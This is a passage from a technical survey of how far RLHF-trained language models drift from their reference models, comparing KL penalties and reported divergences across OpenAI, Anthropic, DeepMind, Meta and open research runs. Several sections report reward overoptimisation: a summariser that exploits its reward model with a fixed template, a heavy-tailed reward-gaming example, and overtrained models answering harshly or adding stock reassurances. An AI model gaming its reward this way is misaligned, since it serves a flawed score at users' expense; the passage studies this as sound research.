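Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL by five, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. This is close to the factor of four expected if rewards followed a bell curve and training reached the optimum, where the KL would be proportional to 1/β². But for the theory to give these values, the reward would need a standard deviation of only about 0.3 on the supervised model's samples. The real spread was probably larger, since the reward model's average score for the very short human summaries that the team had filtered out was more than 0.5 points below its average for the others. If so, these runs stopped well short of the optimum for their β.

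Each coefficient has only one run, and the 2019 experiments had shown that the random seed can affect results. Still, a fivefold rise that follows the coefficient so closely is unlikely to be chance, and the penalty almost certainly affected how far these models drifted.

A fourth run, with β = 0.35, ended at a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. It used an earlier supervised model and an earlier reward model, so it is not directly comparable with the other three.

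The two final models both used β = 0.05, and the KL was 18.0 nats for the smaller one and 14.0 nats for the larger. The larger model also had a larger reward model, a lower learning rate and half the batch size, so these figures don't show that larger models drift less. Summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the KL was at least about 0.38 nats per token for the smaller model and 0.29 for the larger.

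Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A drift of 18 nats was therefore compatible with a large gain in quality. The models also learned to write longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues found that length explains about a third of the preference gap between human feedback and supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters. The change in length must account for part of the measured KL, but the paper doesn't report how much.

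The team sampled at a temperature of zero for its final human evaluations, always taking the most likely token. But the KL penalty applies to the full range of outputs the model might sample, so the figures of 18 and 14 nats describe the models as trained and don't measure how much the summaries that labellers read had changed.

### Where human preference peaked

To find out how far optimisation could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained models with different values of β against an earlier reward model and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with human ones. Quality first improved as the KL grew, then fell behind the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A graph of preference against KL shows the peak, but the text and tables give no number for it.

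The printed KL furthest past the peak is 250 nats, for a model whose outputs appear in the appendix. Over 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token in these summaries was well over a hundred times more likely under the trained model than under the supervised one. The summaries all follow one template, though they still convey roughly what each post was about. They accuse someone of "stubbornly" doing something, misspell "postpones" in the same way, insert three question marks and end with a plea for help. The table of runs omits this model, so its β is unknown.

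Even if the paper printed the position of the peak, it would not be a general limit, because it depends on which samples the reward model was trained on. The reward model behind the graph was trained on comparisons that included only one model trained by reinforcement learning, the one at 1.8 nats. The newer reward model, used for the final models, was also trained on comparisons of summaries by the models at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. More than 8,000 of these comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, either the one at 9.4 nats or the one at 19.0. The final 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 18 nats, which was within the range covered by the newer reward model's training data. Collecting new comparisons from drifted models can thus make a previously excessive KL safe.

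The reference's own probabilities also became less useful as a guide to quality. For pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed 59% of the time with a rule that prefers the summary to which that model assigned higher probability. For pairs from the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, they agreed with the same rule 48% of the time, no better than chance, but still agreed with the reward model 62% of the time. The rule partly reflects length, because longer summaries are less likely, and labellers often prefer longer ones. Even so, once a model has moved 14 nats from the reference, choosing the output closer to the reference does not identify the better one.

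The same paper compares PPO with best-of-n. At a given average reward, labellers judged the two methods to be of similar quality, but PPO's KL from the supervised model was larger. The gap may be smaller than reported, because the best-of-n samples came from the supervised model at a temperature of 0.7 and the formula measures KL from that sharpened distribution. Best-of-n's KL from the supervised model at a temperature of 1 would also include the effect of the sharpening, which could add several nats over a 48-token summary.

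### Stopping at a KL budget

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The models searched, followed links, collected quotations and wrote a paragraph-length answer with references. Most questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The team fine-tuned models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then used these supervised models as the reference models for reinforcement learning.

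All three sizes used β = 0.02, but the coefficient did not decide where training ended. The team set a KL budget, measured from the supervised model and summed over an episode, and picked the stopping point by the reward model's score within that budget. For the largest model, they compared a couple of budgets through human evaluation, and the results guided the budgets for the other two. The appendix prints these stopping points:

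| Model size (parameters) | PPO iterations | KL per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 19 | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 30 | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 18 | about 12 nats |

The middle model trained longest and moved least, so the table shows no simple relation between KL and either model size or training time.

Nakano and colleagues used 65,536 separate completions per iteration. They report that such large iterations made the KL grow more slowly at first and made training less sensitive to β until close to convergence. They could therefore, to some extent, use early stopping instead of tuning β.

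WebGPT's KL penalty was light. In both WebGPT and Stiennon et al.'s summarisation work, a difference in reward model score represents the log odds of a human preference. At β = 0.02 and 12 nats, the WebGPT penalty subtracts 0.24 points, equivalent to a 56% preference. At β = 0.05 and 18 nats, the summarisation penalty subtracts 0.9 points, equivalent to a 71% preference. If training had continued, the smaller penalty would have done less to limit further drift in the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT model.

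The phrase "KL per episode" is ambiguous. A complete episode includes the browsing commands as well as the answer. To improve sample efficiency (how much the model learns from a given number of episodes), the team followed each complete episode with 15 more in which the model only wrote a new answer from the same references. Their description doesn't specify whether the average covers those shorter episodes. If it does, the figure mostly reflects answer writing, and the browsing may have changed by a different amount.

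The table covers only reinforcement learning, so the KL divergence for best-of-n has to be calculated from the formula, which gives 3.2 nats between best-of-64 and the distribution it samples. In human evaluations, people preferred the 175-billion-parameter supervised model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning, at about 12 nats, the model's answers were preferred to those same ordinary answers only 58% of the time.

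Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Best-of-64 uses far more computing power for each answer. Unlike a single attempt, it also lets the system visit many more web pages and judge the results afterwards. And the reward model was trained mainly on answers from supervised and best-of-n systems, so its scores may have been less reliable for a model changed by reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little extra benefit, so the team did not use it in the three WebGPT models that it evaluated in most detail, and the 12-nat model was not among them.

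### InstructGPT: settings without a distance

Ouyang and colleagues used the two-epoch reference model and the β of 0.02 described earlier. They ran reinforcement learning for 256,000 episodes, or roughly eight answers to each of about 31,000 prompts. The 2020 summarisation runs had four times as many episodes, and the 2019 runs had eight times as many.

The InstructGPT paper appears to give no KL in nats for any of its models. When the team varied the KL coefficient, it reported the effect on rewards and benchmark scores. Readers can't work out the KL from the training settings either. WebGPT used the same coefficient, but the two aren't directly comparable, because WebGPT's team used KL to choose the stopping point, its episodes included browsing, and its reward model learned from a different kind of comparison. InstructGPT's short training run might have kept it close to its reference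 model, or might still have moved it a long way.

A KL figure for InstructGPT would describe only part of what limited the model's drift. The main version, which the paper calls PPO-ptx, also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This penalised the model for getting worse at predicting fixed text that it had not written. A model could predict that text well and still have a large KL on customers' prompts.

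The published results show a large change from the base model. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. InstructGPT's training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show how far reinforcement learning alone moved the model.

### The figures side by side

The table lists all the figures. The trained model is the first argument in every KL divergence. The WebGPT paper does not state the direction, but the form of its penalty implies it.

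| Model pair (trained‖reference) | Direction | Unit | β | KL | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 774M, positive style‖GPT-2 tuned on books | trained first | nats per 24 tokens | varied by controller | 10 (target) | Ziegler and colleagues, text |
| GPT-2 774M, descriptive style‖GPT-2 tuned on books | trained first | nats per 24 tokens | varied by controller | 6 (target) | same, text |
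| GPT-2 124M, simulated labels‖GPT-2 tuned on books | trained first | nats per 24 tokens | varied by controller | 8 (target) | same, figure caption |
| GPT-2 774M summarisers‖pretrained GPT-2 | trained first | none | 0.1 news, 0.03 Reddit | not printed | none |
| 1.3B summariser, first reward model‖supervised model | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | 0.35 | 1.8 | Stiennon and colleagues, appendix table |
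| 1.3B summariser, third reward model‖supervised model | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | 0.10 | 3.8 | same |
| Same pair, lower β | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | 0.07 | 9.4 | same |
| Same pair, lowest β | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | 0.05 | 19.0 | same |
| Final 1.3B summariser‖supervised model | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | 0.05 | 18.0 | same |
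| Final 6.7B summariser‖supervised model | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | 0.05 | 14.0 | same |
| Overoptimised summariser‖supervised model | trained first | nats per summary (inferred) | not printed | 250 | same, figure caption |
| WebGPT 760M‖supervised model | trained first | nats per episode | 0.02 | 10.5 | Nakano and colleagues, appendix table |
| WebGPT 13B‖supervised model | trained first | nats per episode | 0.02 | 6.8 | same |
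| WebGPT 175B‖supervised model | trained first | nats per episode | 0.02 | about 12 | same |
| InstructGPT‖two-epoch supervised model | trained first | none | 0.02 | appears unreported | none |

M stands for million parameters and B for billion.

The teams settled on KL divergences between 6 and 18 nats, although their models ranged from 760 million to 175 billion parameters. This similarity is limited evidence of a general pattern, because the teams chose most of the values, either directly or by tuning against human judgements. They also shared methods and members, including Jeff Wu, who co-wrote all four papers.

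The similarity also disappears when the totals are divided by length. Ziegler's targets amount to 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token, and Stiennon's final models are at 0.29 and 0.38 or above. A sample answer that Nakano and colleagues print runs to about 130 words, or perhaps 160 tokens. At that length, the largest WebGPT model's 12 nats come to less than 0.1 per token, and counting the browsing commands would lower the figure further. The model therefore drifted less per token than the summarisers did.

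Almost all of these reference models had already been fine-tuned. WebGPT, InstructGPT and the later summarisers started from models fine-tuned on demonstrations or human summaries, and Ziegler's style models started from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on books. Only Ziegler's first summarisers used an unmodified pretrained model as the reference, and their KL was not published. None of the published figures therefore measures how far a model moved from its pretrained base.

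## What Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta reported

Starting in 2022, other developers reported training large models with a KL penalty. Anthropic gave the approximate size of the divergence, while DeepMind and Meta described the penalty and, for most of their models, its weight.

### Anthropic's first RLHF assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained chat models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between pairs of responses. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained with PPO on about 500,000 prompts, using the usual penalty for KL divergence from the initial model.

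After trying a range of settings, Anthropic chose a KL coefficient of 0.001 (written λ in its paper and β in OpenAI's). It wrote that the penalty probably had a very minor effect during most of training, because the KL was typically below 100, and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". At 100 nats, the penalty subtracts only 0.1 from the reward, a difference equivalent to a 52.5% preference.

The figure of 100 is a loose ceiling that the team mentioned in passing in 2022. They gave no unit, but it is almost certainly nats, because an appendix gives the logarithm of 64 as 4.2. The figure is a total per response, since the reward model scores one response per prompt. Most of the runs limited responses to 128 tokens, so a response in those runs with 100 nats of divergence would average at least 0.78 nats per token. Because the team wrote "typically", it is unclear which model sizes and which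 stage of training the ceiling covers.

There is less doubt about how the samples were drawn. Bai and colleagues noticed that people preferred their RLHF models without top-p sampling, and suggested that this was because training had not used it either. If so, the samples used to estimate the KL came from the model's full distribution.

The reference also stayed fixed. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the team collected new comparisons from its latest models, then retrained both the reward model and the chat model. Each new chat model started from the same kind of initial model instead of continuing from the last one, so drift could not build up unnoticed across rounds.

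### A reference without demonstrations

The initial model in these runs was trained by context distillation rather than on human demonstrations. The team took a prompt that makes a language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and put it in front of a mixture of pretraining text and material from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter base model over this text and stored its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of all sizes to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

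The largest model was therefore learning to imitate its own prompted behavior. Its training loss, also a KL divergence, fell to very low values. Bai and colleagues describe the step as much more like simple prompting than like InstructGPT's supervised stage, and say they fine-tuned purely through reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's figure of 100 includes almost everything that human feedback taught the model, unlike the KL from OpenAI's supervised models. The higher figure than the summarisers' 14 and 18 nats therefore does not show that Anthropic constrained training less, because reinforcement learning had to teach the model more.

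The figure is not the distance from the base model. By the split described earlier, that distance also includes the change made by distillation, averaged over the final model's responses. The low training loss doesn't measure this change because it comes from a different set of texts. The gap was probably larger for the smaller models, which learned to imitate a model up to 4,000 times their size.

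Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes RLHF runs that started directly from pretrained models, because the team had seen little benefit from distillation and a much larger improvement from reinforcement learning. If the penalty was still measured from the starting model, the KL in those runs was the full drift from the base model, which hardly anyone tracked in other published runs. The paper's account of the training gives no value for this KL.

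### Reward against the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues also found that reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL from the initial model for much of training. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained chat models against the first reward model and measured reward with the second.

Chat models of different sizes trained against the same reward model had roughly parallel lines. The pattern was clearest with the 52-billion-parameter reward models. Smaller chat models were harder to keep stable, and the team cut some runs short. These runs also limited responses to 32 tokens, a quarter of the limit used elsewhere.

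A rising reward model score may not mean better answers. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Crowdworkers' ratings of later models also improved less than the reward model predicted, but a good part of that gap arose because the scores came from single responses added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models.

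### Why a square root

The explanation that Bai and colleagues offer is that KL is second-order in a small change to the model, while reward is first-order. The algebra is short. Suppose training multiplies the reference's probability of each response by a factor close to one:

$$p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\,\big(1+\varepsilon\,g(y)\big)$$

The function $g$ describes which responses become more likely and which less, and the small number ε gives the size of the change. Probabilities must sum to one, so $g$ averages to zero under the reference model.

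The log-ratio of a response is $\log(1+\varepsilon g)$, which is approximately $\varepsilon g-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2g^2$. Multiplying by $1+\varepsilon g$ and dropping terms smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ leaves $\varepsilon g+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2g^2$. The first part averages to zero, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_q[g^2]$$

The gain in average reward keeps its first-order term:

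$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_q[g\,r]=\varepsilon\,\rho\,\sigma_r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[g^2]}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward on the reference's samples and ρ is the correlation between $g$ and the reward. Solving the first equation for ε and substituting gives

$$\text{gain in reward}\approx\rho\,\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Suppose a reference model gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and one response earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. Raising the better response's probability to 0.55 increases the expected reward by 0.05 and produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Raising it to 0.60 doubles the reward gain to 0.10 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.020 nats.

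According to the formula, the line should be straight under two conditions. The direction of the change must stay the same as the model moves, because a turn towards responses less closely linked to reward lowers ρ and flattens the line. The first-order term must also be non-zero. Bai and colleagues argue that it is, because nobody had optimised the initial model for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak where small changes gain nothing. A model that had already been through RLHF with a similar reward model might be close to such a peak, and its line could look different.

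The lines are parallel only if the product $\rho\sigma_r$ is about the same for small and large models. A larger model then starts with a higher score but gains reward at the same rate.

### Is the change really small?

Because reward grew linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in practice, Bai and colleagues conclude that most of RLHF training stays in the small-change regime. Large changes can produce the same linear relation, so the relation alone doesn't support this conclusion. If rewards on the reference model's samples are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the optimal model under the KL penalty gains exactly $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in reward, whether the KL is 0.05 or 50 nats.

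Best-of-n sampling gives almost the same line. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 4, 64 and 1,000 samples scores about 1.03, 2.34 and 3.24 standard deviations above average. These gains are 91% to 94% of the formula's value at ρ = 1, although the KL ranges from 0.64 to 5.9 nats. Bai and colleagues point out that the best-of-n results in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper scale similarly, and suggest that reinforcement learning may change a model in much the same way as selecting among its original outputs.

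A KL of tens of nats is also large for a whole response. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the reference, so an expansion around a ratio of one fails. The small-change interpretation is more plausible for individual tokens. Ten nats over 128 tokens is less than 0.08 per token, so each next-token distribution could stay close to the reference's while the total grows large. The KL would still be roughly quadratic in the size of the change, because it would be a sum of many small quadratic terms. For the reward to stay linear, though, the effects of these changes would have to add up across the response without much interaction, and the straight line is the main evidence that they do.

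### What the relation might be used for

Bai and colleagues offer several conjectures about the relation, which they say needs further study. One is that if the lines for different model sizes really are parallel, a team could predict a larger model's score by training a small model, measuring its slope, and adding the implied gain to the larger model's starting score.

In "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022), Anthropic's researchers ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or concentrates it on a subset of what it already does, a question they call "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They suggest that such concentration might correspond to the part of training where reward is linear in the square root of KL. They also hope that a predictable relationship between reward and KL will make unexpected behaviour during training easier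 to detect.

Their boldest guess is that the line is an upper limit on reward at a given KL. The small-change formula supports this, since a correlation can't exceed one, so the gain can't exceed $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For larger changes, the limit depends on how often the reference model produces extreme rewards. It holds exactly if the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve, but fails if extreme rewards are more common than that.

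Suppose the reference model writes some response once in a trillion samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of one million. A trained model that writes it once in a thousand samples gains about 1,000 points of average reward, for a KL of about 0.02 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this kind of failure and argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification. Whether the conjectured limit holds for a particular reward model therefore depends on the scores it gives to very rare responses, which ordinary sampling is unlikely to find.

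The relation between reward and KL is also less regular across separate runs than within a single run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new training method with PPO on summaries and dialogues. Across runs with different KL coefficients, final reward does not rise steadily with final KL from the SFT model, which the paper attributes to considerable statistical noise in training. A line fitted to one run may therefore predict poorly where another run will finish.

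### The same coefficient from a different start

*Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of a language model that follows written principles. Every reinforcement learning run used the earlier paper's hyperparameters, so λ was again 0.001. The models trained on human feedback started from pretrained models, but those trained on AI feedback started from a model fine-tuned for one pass on responses that another model had revised to be less harmful.

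For the AI-feedback models, KL from the model that RL started from would leave out drift from the earlier supervised stage, which had already made the model much less harmful than its base.

The team saw overoptimisation in the AI-feedback models. With too much training, the models responded to harmful prompts too harshly or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The paper does not give the KL at which this began.

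### DeepMind's mixing weight and its ambiguous teacher

DeepMind's GopherCite, which *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes, is a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and backs up each answer with a quotation. It started reinforcement learning from an SFT model, which also served as the reference. The algorithm was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO. DeepMind added the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward:

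$$\text{loss}=\alpha\cdot\text{KL penalty}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{A2C loss}$$

The team compared α = 0.1 with α = 0.05 and chose 0.1. This number is not comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's coefficients, because the penalty applies to the next-token distribution at each position and counts only the divergence there. A penalty included in the reward also counts any later divergence that a token leads to. The paper's training appendix gives the mixing weight but no KL.

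The published results also don't include GopherCite's KL divergence from its SFT model. On a set of factual questions, raters judged 60.9% of GopherCite's first answers plausible and supported by the quotation, compared with 50.4% for the SFT model. Choosing the best of 64 SFT answers raised the share to 80.0%, and that method moves at most 3.2 nats from the SFT model. Readers can't tell whether the reinforcement learning model, which scored lower, drifted more or less than best-of-64 sampling did.

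DeepMind trained Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue model, on human preferences and on judgements about whether it broke specific rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a penalty on the KL divergence between the model in training and the "initial *teacher* language model", intended to stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response.

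It is unclear whether Sparrow's teacher was the SFT model or the pretrained model. The word "initial" suggests the SFT model, since reinforcement learning started from it, but a diagram caption describes the teacher's layers as pretrained parameters. If the teacher was the pretrained model, the KL was already above zero before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty also worked against what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning.

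DeepMind's Sparrow generated its training responses with top-p sampling. According to the paper, this made the data differ from the model's full distribution, and training did not correct for the difference. A KL averaged over those samples would be biased, as explained earlier. The paper's description of the training gives neither a KL coefficient nor a KL value.

DeepMind also froze the first 48 of GopherCite's 80 layers and the first 64 of Sparrow's 80, mainly to save memory. This limits which weights can change, but it doesn't cap the KL, since changes to the last layers alone can alter the output probabilities a great deal.

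### Meta's Llama 2 and other released models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models that Meta released along with their base models. Meta set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. It used the penalty to keep training stable and to discourage responses that get high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people.

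These coefficients are easier to interpret than most because Meta whitened the reward scores, which normally means rescaling them to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If rewards on that scale followed a bell curve, the optimal model would be 5,000 nats from its reference at β = 0.01 and 20,000 nats at 0.005. No real run would get close to those distances. Meta trained for between 200 and 400 iterations of 512 responses each and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the stopping point probably affected the final distance more than the optimum did. The training details don't include the KL at that point.

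*Baichuan 2* (2023) describes two released chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for which the KL coefficient β fell from 0.2 to 0.005 over 350 iterations. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve, this 40-fold cut increases the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference 1,600-fold. The penalty therefore constrained the model much more tightly in the early iterations than in the later ones, and an average coefficient would not describe either stage.

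The table brings these settings together. "None given" means that the account of the training settings contains no KL value.

| Model pair (trained‖reference) | Direction | Unit | Coefficient | KL | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic RLHF models, up to 52B‖context-distilled model | trained first | nats per response (inferred) | 0.001 | typically below 100 | Bai and colleagues, text |
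| Best-of-64 from a 52B context-distilled model‖the same model | trained first | nats per response | none | 4.2 (3.2 by the exact formula) | same, appendix |
| Anthropic RLHF models, later paper‖pretrained model | trained first (same method) | none | 0.001 | none given | *Constitutional AI*, text |
| Anthropic AI-feedback models‖model tuned on revisions | trained first (same method) | none | 0.001 | none given | same |
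| GopherCite 280B‖SFT model | not written out | none | α = 0.1, a mixing weight | none given | *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, appendix |
| Sparrow 70B‖"teacher", SFT or pretrained | not written out | none | none given | none given | *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, text |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B and 13B‖original policy | trained first (implied) | none | 0.01 | none given | *Llama 2*, text |
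| Llama 2 chat, 34B and 70B‖original policy | trained first (implied) | none | 0.005 | none given | same |
| Baichuan 2 chat, 7B and 13B‖reference model | trained first (implied) | none | 0.2 falling to 0.005 | none given | *Baichuan 2*, text |

The two figures for best-of-64 differ because Bai and colleagues used log n, which is the divergence of a model that always draws from the top 1/64 of the reference model's outputs. The best of 64 random samples sometimes falls outside that top 1/64.

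### What outsiders can learn about deployed models

For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Open releases allow a partial check. Anyone can compare a Llama 2 chat model with its base model, as Qi and colleagues did for harmful answers, but the difference includes the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer now trains without a KL penalty, it has no penalty coefficient to publish, so only a separate measurement would show the drift.

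Anthropic's KL coefficient of 0.001 is still used in research. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports PPO runs on Anthropic's published comparison data with the coefficient fixed at that value. The runs used a newer reward model from another developer and allowed responses of up to 256 tokens, twice Anthropic's usual limit, so the same coefficient may impose a different penalty per nat relative to the spread of the rewards.

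## What open training runs recorded

Open projects publish more about their training runs than most laboratories do. They often release the code and data along with the weights, and sometimes the logs, which record the KL divergence from the reference model throughout training. Readers can tell from these logs whether the model was still drifting when training stopped, which they cannot tell from a final figure such as OpenAI's 18 nats.

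The open runs are small, mostly using models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and research teams ran them to study training methods. Several teams published the KL only as a graph and described its shape in words, but in some of these cases other published numbers bound the divergence.

### A rise and then a fall

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied why RLHF makes answers longer. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three tasks: general questions from WebGPT's comparison data, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations with machine-generated preferences from the RLCD dataset. Each run started from a public SFT model, which was also the reference, and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. To save memory, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones.

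The KL usually fell during the last half of training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model has already optimised for reward by then, so the KL term pulls it back towards its starting point. This is plausible, because KL grows only with the square of a small change, so the penalty has almost no effect at first. Early updates also raise the probability of anything that appeared in high-scoring responses, including wording that didn't affect the score. Once the reward levels off, the penalty is the main influence on those incidental changes, and it can undo them with little loss of reward.

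A falling KL is therefore only weak evidence that the penalty had some effect, because the KL can also fall for other reasons, such as shorter responses.

The final KL also depends on when training stops, because of the curve's shape. The runs lasted 150 to 200 steps of 64 responses each, or at most 12,800 responses, compared with a million in OpenAI's summarisation runs. The team chose the run length for each dataset partly to give the KL time to come down. Stopping halfway would probably have produced a model with a higher KL and a similar reward.

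### A ceiling from the reward gain

The description of these curves includes no values in nats, but the published rewards allow a rough upper limit. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL, and the KL is zero at the start. If a run ends with a better penalised score than it started with, the reward gained must be larger than the penalty paid:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\text{gain in reward}}{\beta}$$

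Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a coefficient of 0.12, three times their default. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of runs.

| Task | Reward gain, β = 0.04 | KL at most, nats | Reward gain, β = 0.12 | KL at most, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 0.70 | 17.5 | 0.39 | 3.3 |
| Stack Exchange questions | 0.69 | 17.3 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| RLCD conversations | 1.10 | 27.5 | 0.80 | 6.7 |

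These limits are approximate. Another set of results in the same paper gives slightly different gains, which would put the three limits for β = 0.04 between 20 and 24 nats. The team also measured rewards on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p sampling and a repetition penalty, so the scores may differ from those in training. The limits apply to the end of a run, and the KL could have been higher earlier.

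The true values may be well below the limits. If rewards followed a bell curve and training reached the optimum, the KL would be half the limit, or about 9 to 14 nats at β = 0.04. That is within the 6 to 18 nats that OpenAI's teams settled on, although the comparison relies on an idealised formula.

Tripling the penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 reduced the reward gain on all three tasks, by between a quarter and two-thirds. On the WebGPT questions, answers averaged 100 tokens before reinforcement learning, 230 after training at 0.04 and 120 after training at 0.12. On the other two tasks, the higher coefficient changed the average length by only a few tokens, so a tighter penalty doesn't reliably stop answers from growing.

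The logged KL also does not cover all the text that people read in the WebGPT answers. The team cut responses off at 156 tokens during training on this task but allowed 256 in the evaluation. The log therefore does not measure drift after token 156, and a typical evaluated answer was longer than that.

### Reward against KL across many runs

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, a Cambridge paper, compares PPO with a new algorithm, KLQ, over a range of KL coefficients. The experiments used Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the Reddit summarisation task from OpenAI's 2020 work and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The SFT and reward models came from public releases, and each SFT model was also the reference. The default KL coefficient was 0.05. A standard run lasted 75,000 episodes, about a thirteenth as long as OpenAI's runs, and took around five hours on four GPUs.

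KLQ treats drift as a direct expression of expected reward. Suppose $Q$ is the estimated outcome after choosing a particular token and $V$ is the estimate for the position before the choice. KLQ assumes that

$$\log\frac{p(\text{token})}{q(\text{token})}=\frac{Q-V}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, a token that improves the expected outcome by 0.1 should have a log-ratio of 2 nats, which makes it about 7.4 times more likely than under the reference. Halving β doubles the log-ratio. The same relation holds at the optimum of the ordinary penalised objective, so it also describes PPO's target for each token. Neither algorithm is certain to reach that optimum in a short run.

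Final reward did not rise steadily with final KL across these runs. The researchers plotted results on prompts held out of training, and the curves were similar for each algorithm. They smoothed the curves, so individual runs varied more than the graph suggests, and they say they lacked the computing power for many repeat runs.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's summarisation runs, where halving β multiplied the KL by five. Those runs showed how β affects the KL, while the Cambridge graph relates the KL to the reward. Lowering β can reliably increase drift even if more drift doesn't reliably increase the reward.

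Two models with similar reward and KL can also write different text. The Cambridge team asked GPT-4o mini to compare answers from the two algorithms, and it usually preferred KLQ's, most clearly on summaries at high coefficients. The test used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the preference is uncertain. If it is real, the answers differed in quality in ways that neither the reward model nor the KL captured.

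### Runs with several rounds

Some open projects repeat the reward model and reinforcement learning stages, which makes their KL logs harder to interpret. *Safe RLHF* (2023), like *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, resets the reference to the latest model after each round, so the logged KL starts again from zero in round two. A low KL in that round doesn't mean the model is close to Alpaca-7B, the SFT model used as the first reference in *Safe RLHF*.

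Adding the final KL values of the two rounds does not give the total drift either. By the split described earlier, the total is the second round's KL plus the average log-ratio of the first round's model to Alpaca over the final model's responses. The first round's KL averages the same log-ratio over its own model's responses, which may be quite different from the final model's. Computing the total requires scoring the final model's responses under Alpaca.

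### What DPO's β controls

DPO also uses a reference model and a coefficient called β, which sets the target of training. Only a measurement on the finished model shows how far it moved from the reference model, so a published β is not a substitute.

Write $L_w$ for the log-ratio of the preferred response in a pair and $L_l$ for the log-ratio of the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(L_w-L_l)\big)$$

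where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. If people prefer the first response 73% of the time, the log odds are 1, and the loss over many such judgements is lowest when $L_w-L_l$ equals 1/β. That is a gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

Training may not reach this target. In most datasets the target isn't finite, because each pair usually appears with a single label and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Training slows as the gap widens. At a gap of 3/β, which is 30 nats for β = 0.1 and 300 for β = 0.01, the gradient that widens it has dropped to about a tenth of its initial strength. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine how large the gap becomes.

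The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A model with log-ratios of +10 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one has the same loss as a model with −40 and −50. The second model makes both responses far less likely than the reference model does, so it must have moved that probability to responses that aren't in the dataset. The KL divergence depends on those responses, which DPO never samples or scores during training.

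### Log-ratios in DPO models

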